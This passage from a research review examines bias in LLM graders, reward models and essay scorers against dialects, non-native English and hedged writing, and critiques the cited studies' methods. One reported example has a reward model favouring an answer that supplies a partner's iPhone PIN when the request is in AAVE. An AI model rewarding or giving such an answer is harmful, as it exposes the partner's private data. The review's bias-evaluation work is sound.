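Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, provide something close to that missing comparison. They rewrote answers to 20 essay questions in casual English with slang, and had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B grade both versions out of 10. They instructed the models not to penalise informal language or non-standard English. The casual essays still lost 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, whereas casual answers in mathematics and programming lost almost nothing. Informality alone can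 therefore lower a grade, at least where the grader has no definite right answer to check. But no human graded both versions, so some of the essays may have lost precision along with their formality.

### Reward models and converted text

An LLM judge may have picked up its bias against a dialect from the reward model that helped train it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench items, each consisting of a request, a better answer and a worse one. It used software rules to convert the requests and answers into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), then measured how often each model still gave the better answer the higher reward. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. For the request "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly gave the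 higher reward to a refusal. When the request became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model gave the higher reward to an answer that supplied a PIN.

The team also compared the rewards for the two versions of each answer. All 17 models scored the standard version higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as a large effect. When the team repeated the comparison on 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored Standard English higher, nine scored AAVE higher, and two showed no significant difference.

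The reversal weakens the claim that reward models generally penalise AAVE. The RewardBench answers were originally in Standard English, and software converted them to AAVE. The human pairs began as tweets and speech in AAVE, which people then rewrote in Standard English. In both sets, most models scored the original higher, as they would if they simply penalised rewritten text. That can't explain every result, since six models scored the human rewrites higher. The human pairs are also an imperfect test, because they are mostly social media posts with no request attached, which reward models aren't trained to score.

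Converting text into a dialect by rule can also produce sentences that nobody would write. AAVE speakers rated the output of Mire and colleagues' spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Rules for other varieties can do much worse. *EnDive* (2025), a set of test questions in several dialects, reproduces a rule-based attempt at Indian English: "All eels are fishs. No fishs are plants." A low score for that text would not be evidence of prejudice against Indians.

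The 4-point loss of accuracy depends on the same converted text, and nobody asked people to choose again between the converted answers. The study does establish that many reward models become less reliable when the wording changes in ways typical of AAVE. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) supports this more cautious conclusion. It found that reward models gave higher values to isolated words found only in AAVE than to words found only in Standard English. In complete reasoning problems they often penalised the dialect, but by how much depended on the task and the model.

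Mire and colleagues also found, again using converted text, that when the request was in AAVE, all 17 models gave a higher reward to an answer in Standard English than to the same answer in AAVE. They count this as a harm, but they cite a study in which AAVE speakers found an AAVE chatbot less trustworthy than one that used Standard English. A preference for chatbot answers in Standard English may suit many users and still harm them if it also affects how the chatbot grades them.

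### Comparing applicants and naming the dialect

Funders and employers often need a ranking, so they may have a model compare submissions directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested whether direct comparison increases bias. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann's team and asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated one tweet at a time, they gave the standard version better ratings on nearly every trait. The gap was moderate for articulation (0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations) and very small for determination. When the models rated both versions together, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's average gap grew by about half. Other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase.

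Part of this increase may come from the design, because the two tweets say the same thing and a model rating them side by side has little except dialect to tell them apart. Two real proposals would differ in their ideas, methods and budgets, so dialect might count for less. The result is most relevant to close decisions between similar applicants. It also means an evaluator can pass an audit that scores texts one at a time and do worse when it ranks them.

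Kondapally and colleagues also tried telling the model which dialect each tweet was in. In side-by-side ratings, this widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. They present the finding as contrary to Hofmann's, but Hofmann's team asked what African Americans are like, with no text to judge, whereas Kondapally's team attached a label to a piece of writing. Training could easily teach a model to speak well of a group without teaching it to rate the group's dialect fairly. For B's funder, adding "this applicant writes in a regional English" to the prompt could widen the gap.

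To reduce the gap, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. When the model rated tweets one at a time, this narrowed the gap on about half of the traits and widened it on others. The training was less dependable when the model rated tweets side by side. Instructing the model to be fair often helped, but the effect varied with the wording of the instruction and from run to run.

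Stated identity and dialect can also have opposite effects outside grading. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia. Gemma failed 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be a Black man than when the user claimed to be a white man. These failures almost disappeared when the request was in AAVE or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. However, the study represented each dialect with a single invented instruction, such as "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and 98% of the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than outright refusals. The models did not grade anything, so the study does not measure how they would score a dialect speaker's work.

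### Englishes outside the United States

AAVE differs from Standard American English both in who speaks it and in how much prestige it has, so a penalty for it could come from either. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tries to separate the two using two Nigerian varieties. Nigerian Standard English is the language of schools and offices, while Nigerian Pidgin is a widely spoken vernacular that many people look down on as "broken English". If models penalise only Pidgin, Nigerian identity alone cannot be the reason.

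They put 260 statements, each in four varieties, to ten open models and asked what the speaker would be like as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. For each adjective they calculated

q = ln P(adjective | dialect) − ln P(adjective | Standard American English),

with an adjustment for the adjective's length. A q of 0.18 means that the adjective is about 20% more probable after the dialect version, because exp(0.18) is about 1.20. For negative adjectives, the average q was 0.154 for AAVE, 0.123 for Pidgin and −0.167 for Nigerian Standard English. The models therefore associated the prestigious Nigerian variety with fewer bad traits than Standard American English. The stereotypes also differed. As tenants, Pidgin speakers drew "corrupt" and "lazy", while AAVE speakers drew "unstable" and "shady".

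Abdullah and Orji conclude that models favour Nigerian Standard English in a formal setting but penalise it among neighbours and roommates. Their figures do not support the claim of a penalty. They averaged q over good and bad adjectives, so a drop in the probability of bad adjectives counts as a penalty. Taken separately, the bad adjectives became less probable in all three settings, and the good ones barely changed among neighbours (−0.018) and roommates (0.024).

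The effects are also small, only modestly larger than those the team got by changing a speaker's favourite colour from red to blue. Pidgin raised the probability of positive adjectives too, so it may partly have confused the models. A language model wrote the Nigerian texts, and two native speakers checked them. The Standard American versions were rewritten tweets, so the Nigerian Standard English may have done well because it was more formal.

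There is less evidence about other varieties, and most of it is not about scoring. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) altered the grammar of test questions and found that models lost the most accuracy on Singaporean English, which, of the varieties tested, differs from standard American English in the most syntactic features. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes an earlier test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten Englishes, in which replies to non-standard varieties showed 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning content and 9% more failures of comprehension. Models also associate Bavarian and Alemannic German with more negative adjectives than standard German, according to work cited in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), a study of Arabic dialects.

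*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to a real selection decision. The researchers recorded 100 Indian and 100 British job seekers answering interview questions, removed names and places from the transcripts, and had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 rate them as a recruiter would. The Indian transcripts scored lower on all four measures, including hireability. Sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary were related to the scores, but the British transcripts still scored higher after controlling for such features. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region had no significant effect.

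However, the study did not compare matched texts. The Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 from one university, while half of the British group were 30 or older and presumably had more work experience to describe. No human recruiter rated the interviews, so nobody knows how large a gap a fair judge would have found. The transcription software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents. The study does not show that Indian English caused the lower scores, but it is a good reason for an Indian employer to test such a tool before using it.

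### Where the penalty could come from

One proposed cause is how developers filter pretraining data, since they discard much of the text they collect from the web. *AboutMe* (2024) describes a common filter, a classifier that scores each page by its similarity to text the developer considers high quality, such as Wikipedia or books. A page in a dialect that rarely appears in that text can score badly regardless of its content.

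In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much African American Vernacular English (AAVE) appears in 12 public training collections. In the main collections, between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents were in AAVE, with the highest share in one that had relatively little filtering. Of the 16 filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove AAVE than mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, so a prestigious reference does not always lead to this bias. The shares are rough because they come from a classifier developed on tweets, and AAVE speakers found no features of the dialect in more than half of the documents they checked.

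Scarcity could explain why models misread AAVE, but it does not by itself explain why they associate it with laziness. In Hofmann's experiments, the larger models were better at processing the dialect and more prejudiced against it. The content of the remaining text may matter more. Speakers judged that about half of the documents with AAVE features were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Hofmann and colleagues point to web pages that parody AAVE, and argue that developers remove openly racist text but have no step to catch this kind of mockery.

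Before a model reads a text, a tokenizer splits it into words and parts of words, and AAVE needs slightly more pieces per word. Yang tested whether this causes the accuracy gap between dialects on reasoning problems by making nine models read character by character. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so tokenization was probably not the main cause. A simple classifier could also identify the dialect from a model's internal state, almost perfectly with ordinary tokenization and at least 86% of the time with single characters. The dialect could therefore still influence a score even after the model has processed the content.

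Preference training could correct these associations, but Mire and colleagues found very little AAVE in the datasets that developers use for it. When both candidate answers are in Standard English, the annotators' choices contain no information about dialect, so the model keeps whatever associations it learned in pretraining.

Annotators' own attitudes are another possible explanation. Earlier research on hate speech found that people's attitudes affect how they label AAVE. Mire and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when annotators choose between answers, but they did not test this. To test it, some annotators who speak AAVE and some who do not would have to compare matched answers in both dialects.

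### How much applies to formal writing

Most of these experiments used tweets, self-introductions of a few sentences or single test questions. People who speak a dialect at home often write Standard English at work, so a grant proposal from an AAVE speaker may contain no AAVE features. Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more AAVE features drew stronger stereotypes, which suggests that a formal document with one or two would be penalized much less than a tweet full of them. The results for Nigerian Standard English also suggest this. A gap of −0.774 on the tone of a self-introduction therefore can't be converted into points lost on a twenty-page proposal, and the loss for a proposal in formal regional English could be close to zero. Applicants who learned English as a second language may have other difficulties in formal essays.

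The risk is greater where institutions collect less formal language, such as recorded job interviews, personal statements and schoolchildren's essays. It may also be greater for proposals that quote people. The well proposal relies on interviews with families who share the pumps, and an accurate transcript would keep their grammar. None of these studies tested a formal document with dialect only in its quotations, so we don't know whether an evaluator would count the villagers' English against the applicant. B's funder could test this by paraphrasing only the quotations in Standard English and scoring the proposal again. Local reviewers would expect the score to fall slightly, because a paraphrase is weaker evidence than a person's own words. If the score rose, the evaluator would probably be penalising the way the villagers speak.

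## How first language and academic style change scores

Most applicants in a new market learned English at school and write formal documents in standard English. Their first language may still affect which words they choose, what mistakes they make, how firmly they state a claim and where in the text they put it. Essay tests provide the longest record of how automated scorers treat such writing, because testing companies have compared machine and human scores by country and language since the 1990s.

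### e-rater and memorised text

In 1999, researchers found that e-rater, the essay-scoring program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), gave Chinese speakers higher scores than human readers did, and Arabic and Spanish speakers lower ones. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali repeated the comparison with a newer version on the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools (*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, 2014). Test takers wrote one essay giving their view on an issue and another analysing an argument, and readers scored each on a six-point scale. For most countries, the human and machine averages were almost the same. But for issue essays from mainland China, e-rater's average was 3.74 and the readers' was 3.29. The difference was much smaller for Taiwan, which shares a language with mainland China, so the team concluded that the cause was cultural rather than linguistic.

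Another ETS team found the same 0.45-point gap in issue essays from 2009 and 2010. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, edited by Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), gives the figures by test centre location.

| Test centre | Essays | Human average | e-rater average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 |
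| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 |

Bridgeman and colleagues suggest that coaching schools in mainland China were responsible. These schools encouraged students to memorise long passages of correct but generic English, known as shell text, and reuse them in the test. TOEFL Resources' *A Few More e-rater Notes*, by a teacher of the TOEFL (ETS's English test for university applicants), gives an example. The student takes a topic from the question, adds "can improve our overall physical condition", and follows it with a memorised sentence about health. Human readers marked down text that drifted off topic, but e-rater couldn't detect the drift. The gap was smaller for the argument essay, where generic sentences are harder to fit in, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

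By e-rater's measures, test takers in China wrote longer essays with more language errors than the average test taker. They also used more sophisticated vocabulary and got a higher score for organisation, which e-rater calculated by counting the parts of the essay. After five expert readers reviewed essays with the largest scoring disagreements, the researchers concluded that e-rater gave too much credit for length and was too lenient about errors.

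Human and e-rater scores differ partly because they are calculated differently. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, report that e-rater adds up features with fixed weights, whereas human readers seem to apply conditional rules. Suppose an essay earns 5 for length, 5 for vocabulary and 2 for grammar, but has no ideas of its own. With equal weights, its score is 4. A reader whose rule is to limit such essays to 3 would give it at most 3, however long it is.

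Shell text is a convention that students learn. According to the 2018 report, quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, ETS trained its readers to treat shell text neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it. Some readers thought that students had used it cleverly to structure their own ideas. E-rater's extra marks were therefore an error by ETS's own standard, and comparing them with human scores was enough to reveal it. The error favoured the foreign writers, so an evaluator built on an incumbent's data does not automatically penalise people who learned to write elsewhere. The groups that lost marks were also not all foreign. On the argument essay, e-rater gave lower scores than readers did to test takers in Taiwan and to African Americans, who averaged about 3.3 from readers and 3.1 from e-rater. More recently, ETS's *AI Assisted Writing Implications for Automated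 Scoring* reported that e-rater also gave AI-generated essays higher scores than human readers did.

How much such errors mattered depended on how ETS used the score. On the GRE, ETS used e-rater's score only to check the first reader's and never counted it toward the result. If the e-rater score, once rounded, differed from the first reader's, a second person read the essay. On the TOEFL, according to ETS researchers quoted by TOEFL Resources, ETS averaged the e-rater and human scores and called in another reader only if they were at least 1.5 points apart. The gap for Chinese speakers was smaller on that test, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the 1.5-point rule would not have caught it.

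### The same band, different scores

Newer scorers use language models, which process the whole text instead of a short list of features. In July 2026, Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* tested Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, after fine-tuning it on 480 human-scored TOEFL essays about two topics. The model was given the official scoring guide in its prompt and returned scores from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. It scored 12,100 essays on eight new topics, 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages, all from real tests in 2006 and 2007.

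ETS has released only a band for each of these essays: low (a human score of 1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). The model's score fell in the right band 77.8% of the time and was off by two bands in only two cases. Accuracy was about the same on all eight topics and varied little by first language, from 75.6% for Italian speakers to 79.8% for Turkish speakers.

But among essays in the same human-rated band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Spanish and Italian than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.21 points for low-rated essays, 0.33 for medium and 0.30 for high. As a result, the model put 85.6% of the high-rated essays by German speakers in the high band, compared with 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers. It moved just over half of the low-rated essays by speakers of the European languages up at least one band, compared with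 34% of those by speakers of the East Asian languages. Yet its overall accuracy was slightly better for Japanese speakers than for German speakers, because most of the Japanese speakers' essays were rated medium, and the model classified nearly all of those correctly.

In the table, the offset is how far a group's scores were above or below the average for their band, in standard deviations.

| First language | Share rated high by people | Offset | Essays in tuning data |
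|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 | 26 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 | 23 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 | 13 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 | 52 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 | 9 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 | 5 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 | 7 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 | 83 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 | 30 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 | 50 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 | 56 |

The number of tuning essays from each language group does not explain the offsets. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number but had opposite offsets, and Chinese speakers wrote the most and still scored below average. The offsets could still come from the scores attached to those essays, or from the much larger body of text that Gemma was trained on before Gayed tuned it.

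Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may be biased, responding to features linked to a first language, such as typical errors or ways of organising an essay, in ways that depart from the scoring guide. Or the European essays may have been better within each band. An essay in the high band can be a 4 or a 5, so if German speakers' high essays were mostly 5s and Japanese speakers' were mostly 4s, an accurate model should score them differently.

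The table gives some support for real differences in essay quality. Ranking the languages by offset gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their share of high essays (rank correlation 0.96), even across regions. Hindi speakers are near the top on both measures, and Italian speakers are in the middle. A group with more high essays would also tend to have better essays within each band, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If scores in each region followed a bell curve that matched the band shares, European writers would be only about 0.1 points ahead in the medium band, not 0.33. Mistakes by the human readers would add to the gap, because a medium essay from a group that usually scores high is more likely to be a good essay that the readers underrated. ETS's unpublished raw scores, or a second human rating of some of the essays, could resolve the question.

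The effect is probably not limited to Gemma. Gayed cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 overrated German speakers more than the other three groups tested. But both studies used the same collection of essays, so they would share any errors in its labels. Chinese speakers gained from e-rater but did worse than Europeans with Gemma. The tests and comparisons differ, but an institution that changes its scorer should not assume that the old pattern will continue.

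A model might also work out that a writer is not a native speaker and let that affect the score. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested this on essays by American schoolchildren. In separate sessions, they asked GPT-4o to guess the writer's language background and to score the essay. When it gave a definite guess, it was right 75% to 87% of the time, but over 90% of the writers on most topics were native speakers, so a high rate of correct guesses doesn't show much skill. On some topics, the scoring error for non-native writers was larger when GPT-4o had identified them correctly.

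This does not show that recognition caused the error. GPT-4o did not have its guess when it scored the essay, and the essays easiest to identify as non-native presumably have the most unusual wording. Five of the six topics also had at most 60 non-native writers each. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study of GPT-4 that found no significant bias by first language. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), which found open models strict about the mechanics of writing, offers a simpler possible explanation. Human raters adjust their expectations to what they know about a student, but a model without that information may default to the standard of an idealised native speaker.

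### Rewriting the same papers

Essay tests cannot fully separate first language from ability, because each group of test takers wrote different essays. In *Style over Substance?* (October 2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues avoided this problem by having Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in four ways. They used 504 anonymised submissions to the AI conference ICLR, half of them accepted and half rejected. Two of the versions followed published findings about native and non-native academic English. The non-native version was still correct, but it used a narrower range of words, stock phrases and sentence patterns. Of the other two, one expressed the claims with more confidence and the other with more caution. Claude was told to keep all claims, numbers, citations and the paragraph structure. Six language models then reviewed one version at a time and rated it from 1 to 10.

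Native-like wording made no significant difference to the overall rating from any of the six models. GPT-5.5, for example, rated the native version higher for 17% of papers, lower for 14%, and the same for the rest. Four of the models rated the native versions slightly better for clarity. To check that the difference was large enough to detect, the team told the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred it 4.3 times as often. Both models could evidently detect the difference, but it did not significantly affect their overall ratings without that instruction. Other studies link linguistic complexity to ChatGPT's research scores, but they compared different papers rather than versions of the same paper.

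This is encouraging for applicants who write correct, plain English, but the rewriting was mild. About two-thirds of the sentences in the non-native versions were identical to the originals, and the instructions prohibited obvious errors and required the argument to stay in its original order. The result does not cover proposals that contain frequent mistakes or order their argument differently, like the well proposal, which opens with a valley.

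Confidence had a much larger effect. All six models preferred the confident version 1.3 to 7 times as often as the cautious one. In the table, a paper counts as accepted if its rating was above 4.5.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
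| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Gemma and Qwen rated most papers far above the threshold, so their decisions almost never changed. Some of the other changes are random, since a model may rate the same text differently on a second try. In the comparison of native and non-native wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also accepted only one version of 16% of the papers, but among those it chose the native version almost as often as the non-native one. When the versions differed in how confident they sounded, nearly all of its changes favoured the confident version. The effect was just as clear with shorter review instructions.

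The team also combined the two kinds of rewriting for 126 papers. All six models preferred confident non-native versions to cautious native ones, and the preference was statistically significant for four of them.

### A penalty for hedging

Hedges are words such as "may" or "suggests" that limit a writer's commitment to a claim, and boosters are words such as "clearly" that express certainty. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. The confident versions were therefore much closer to the originals in their use of hedges than the cautious versions were.

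Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the models reward confident rhetoric, but their further tests mostly show a penalty for hedging. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, while only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals and two scored them significantly below. Adding hedges to the confident versions, to reach 7 per 1,000 words, lowered scores with all three models tested. Adding boosters such as "clearly" to the cautious versions lowered their scores further, perhaps because boosters read oddly alongside hedges such as "may". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had already found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked down text that expressed certainty or uncertainty, and marked down uncertainty more.

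Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the hedges changed the content. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026), drawing on the linguist Ken Hyland, argues that a word like "may" can be part of the claim. "Shared maintenance may keep wells working longer" is a weaker claim than the same sentence without "may", and needs less evidence. An automatic measure of factual consistency with the original was 0.895 for the cautious versions and at least 0.96 for the other three. Removing the hedges and boosters before the comparison raised the cautious versions' figure to 0.935, so these words accounted for only some of the difference. All six models also gave the cautious versions lower marks for soundness, significance and evidence. A careful person might also give lower marks after reading that a result only "appears" to hold.

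No human reviewed the rewritten papers, so we do not know how much people would have lowered their scores. Human scores are not a neutral benchmark either, since Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same abstract lower when it is written in non-native-like English. Comparing a model's scores with human scores would not necessarily reveal its style preferences. On the original papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer to the human average than an individual human reviewer's were, yet it had the strongest preference for confident wording.

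### How writing traditions differ

Hedging varies between subjects. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, to rate the strength of claims in eight journals. The model rated claims as weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in mathematical and technical fields. An evaluator that penalises hedging could therefore disadvantage a historian relative to an engineer from the same university.

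Hedging also varies between languages. Studies that Thelwall reviews found more hedging in English academic writing than in Malay or Spanish, more by native English speakers than by native Vietnamese speakers, and more in German than in Chinese. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) cites a study by Hu and Cao, which found fewer hedges and more boosters in abstracts from Chinese-medium applied linguistics journals than in those from English-medium ones. On this evidence, a penalty for hedging would lower English-speaking scholars' scores more than those of Chinese, Malay or Vietnamese scholars.

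Japanese may be an exception. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) counted expressions of certainty in GPT-4o's answers. In Japanese, 59% of them weakened the claim. In Mandarin, 80% strengthened it, compared with 42% in English. According to the study, the models' answers generally matched documented norms in each language, but a chatbot's answers are weak evidence of how a Japanese scientist writes a proposal in English.

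Most of the studies of academic writing cover only one or a few journals, and several compare texts in different languages. An applicant writing in English may carry over habits from another language, follow a textbook that recommends hedging, or know fewer ways to qualify a claim. In a comparison of journal articles on English teaching, Turkish and native English-speaking authors used hedges and boosters about equally often overall, but the native speakers used a wider range of hedges. An evaluator that marked texts down only for the number of hedges would treat the two groups about the same.

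Research on the order of argument is older and more disputed. Contrastive rhetoric, which compares how people from different language backgrounds organise their writing, began with a 1966 article by the American linguist Robert Kaplan. He studied English essays by foreign students and proposed that each family of languages had its own paragraph pattern. He drew the English pattern as a straight line and the "Oriental" one as a spiral that approaches its subject indirectly. Later researchers instead compared published texts of the same kind. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* cites one example, a 2010 study by Loi and Evans, which found that English and Chinese research articles organise their introductions differently.

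Critics objected that Kaplan inferred cultural ways of thinking from learners' essays, but a roundabout paragraph in such an essay may only show that the writer is inexperienced or struggling with the language. He also grouped very different languages under one label and treated an idealised English as the norm. The applied linguist Ryuko Kubota argued that such contrasts treat changing conventions as fixed traits. Japanese writers also put the main point first, and Japanese academic prose has absorbed Western conventions.

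The e-rater results are consistent with this criticism. Mainland China and Taiwan share a language, but only mainland essays received much higher scores from the machine than from human raters, apparently because of what coaching schools taught. The worked example assumes that panels in B expect the context first. A real funder would have to establish this from its own panels and past awards, and could not infer it from its applicants' language.

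### From caution to culture

A penalty for hedging would become a cultural penalty if applicants from one tradition hedged more in the documents being scored than others with equally strong evidence. They would lose marks for following a convention. This is plausible for some groups, but nobody has tested it directly. Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed the hedging but did not compare authors from different traditions, and the linguists counted hedges without measuring their effect on an evaluator's scores. Gayed compared writers with different first languages but did not examine which features of their essays lowered the scores.

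Natural differences in hedging are also likely to be much smaller than the difference in the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the cautious versions about 0.4 points lower on average than the confident ones, which had roughly 13 fewer hedges per 1,000 words. If the loss were proportional, a paper with twice the originals' rate of hedging would lose about 0.05 points out of 10, which would matter only for submissions very close to the threshold. There is no comparable estimate for the order of argument, because the rewriting kept the paragraphs in their original order.

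A direct test could start with proposals from A and B that reviewers familiar with both traditions consider equally good. Specialists would mark the hedges the evidence requires, and researchers would remove only the others and score the proposals again. If the score gap between the countries narrowed, hedging would explain part of it. The required hedges would need to stay. If the well proposal concludes that shared maintenance "appears" to keep wells working longer, that may be all that logbooks from one valley can support, and an evaluator that scored it higher without "appears" would be rewarding overclaiming.

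## Which methods and kinds of evidence score well

The well proposal supports its claim with an engineer's logbooks and interviews with families, whereas panels in A are used to statistics. A scorer trained on those panels' marks might prefer statistics no matter how the applicant words or orders the argument. Researchers have looked for such preferences mainly by having models score thousands of published articles and checking which features go with high marks. This can reveal a pattern but not its cause. The models also usually read only the title and abstract, so they score a description of the evidence rather than the evidence itself.

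### Longer words

The largest of these studies, Kousha and Thelwall's *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), uses articles from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. REF expert panels rate each article from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. Kousha and Thelwall had three ChatGPT models score 99,277 articles from the 2021 round using the panels' instructions, then averaged the models' scores. In 28 of the 34 subject areas, articles whose abstracts used longer words (more syllables per word) tended to get higher ChatGPT scores. Expert scores had a statistically significant correlation with word length in only 11 areas.

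The comparison makes the experts look less sensitive to word length than they may have been. The REF destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article its department's average, which weakens any correlation. They also had individual scores for 500 articles in each of six health and life science areas. In clinical medicine, the correlation with word length was 0.22 for ChatGPT and 0.04 for these scores, while in biological sciences it was close to zero for both. However, the individual scores were Thelwall's own estimates, not the panels' decisions. (Two tables in the paper seem to have each other's captions, so these figures appear there under a readability measure.)

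In some humanities subjects, the experts seem to have preferred abstracts that were easier to read. Departments with harder abstracts, by a formula that combines word and sentence length, had slightly lower expert scores in philosophy (−0.11) and modern languages (−0.16). By contrast, ChatGPT's scores in philosophy rose with word length (0.21).

Kousha and Thelwall suggest that models may have learned to associate plain grammar with weak manuscripts. But long words are often technical terms, so the correlation could also come from the topic or method. In an experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, rewriting text with native-like wording did not significantly change overall ratings. This is some evidence against a pure style effect, but the rewriting was mild.

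### Viruses and questionnaires

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, looked at topics and methods directly. Two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals by the REF's criteria. Thelwall then split the articles at the median score and compared the words in each half. These are some of the results for GPT-OSS-120B:

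| Word in title or abstract | Lower-scoring half | Higher-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| questionnaire | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| cross-sectional | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| students | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| patients | 30.7% | 24.1% |
| genes | 6.8% | 12.6% |
| virus | 3.2% | 8.7% |

Some of this may reflect differences between journals, since a journal about viruses may be more selective than one that publishes many surveys. Thelwall therefore repeated the comparison within each journal. "Patients" and "retrospective" still went with lower scores in six of the 15 journals, "pilot" in four and "single-center" in three. "Regression" went with higher scores in four and "cohort" in three. But "questionnaire" went with lower scores in only two, and "qualitative" and "interviews" each went with higher scores in one, so the models do not seem to generally score quantitative research higher than qualitative research.

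The pattern within journals looks more like an evidence hierarchy, which ranks study designs by how well they rule out other explanations for a result. In medicine, these hierarchies usually place randomised trials above cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, with case reports and expert opinion near the bottom. A small study that looks back at patients from one hospital would rightly rank below a large cohort study.

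The two models mostly agreed, but Gemma gave relatively higher scores to randomised trials and machine learning, and GPT-OSS to research on viruses. At least one of them must have scored some topics too high or too low, but Thelwall could not tell which one without expert scores for these articles. An earlier study of REF articles that Thelwall cites found that experts also tended to give lower scores to qualitative and educational research, so a model that scores such work lower may be predicting British experts' scores accurately.

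Tourism research shows a similar pattern. Thelwall and Nunkoo (2025), in *Evaluating the quality of tourism research using ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o-mini score 19,426 articles from the field's 50 largest journals. Articles with experiments, advanced statistics or theory scored well, and those with surveys or convenience samples (people who were easy to reach) scored badly. Citation rates followed the same pattern. Tourism researchers therefore seem to share the preference, or at least to cite accordingly, but that doesn't show the preference is justified.

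An older paper, *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Kurt, 2024), reports the scores the same model gave to 117,650 articles from 26 fields. Biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics had the highest averages, and veterinary science the lowest. Within a field, simpler factors (the year of publication, the length of the title and abstract, and the first author's country) together explained only about 12% of the variation in scores. The method could explain much of the rest, but so could real differences in quality.

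### Which settings count as local

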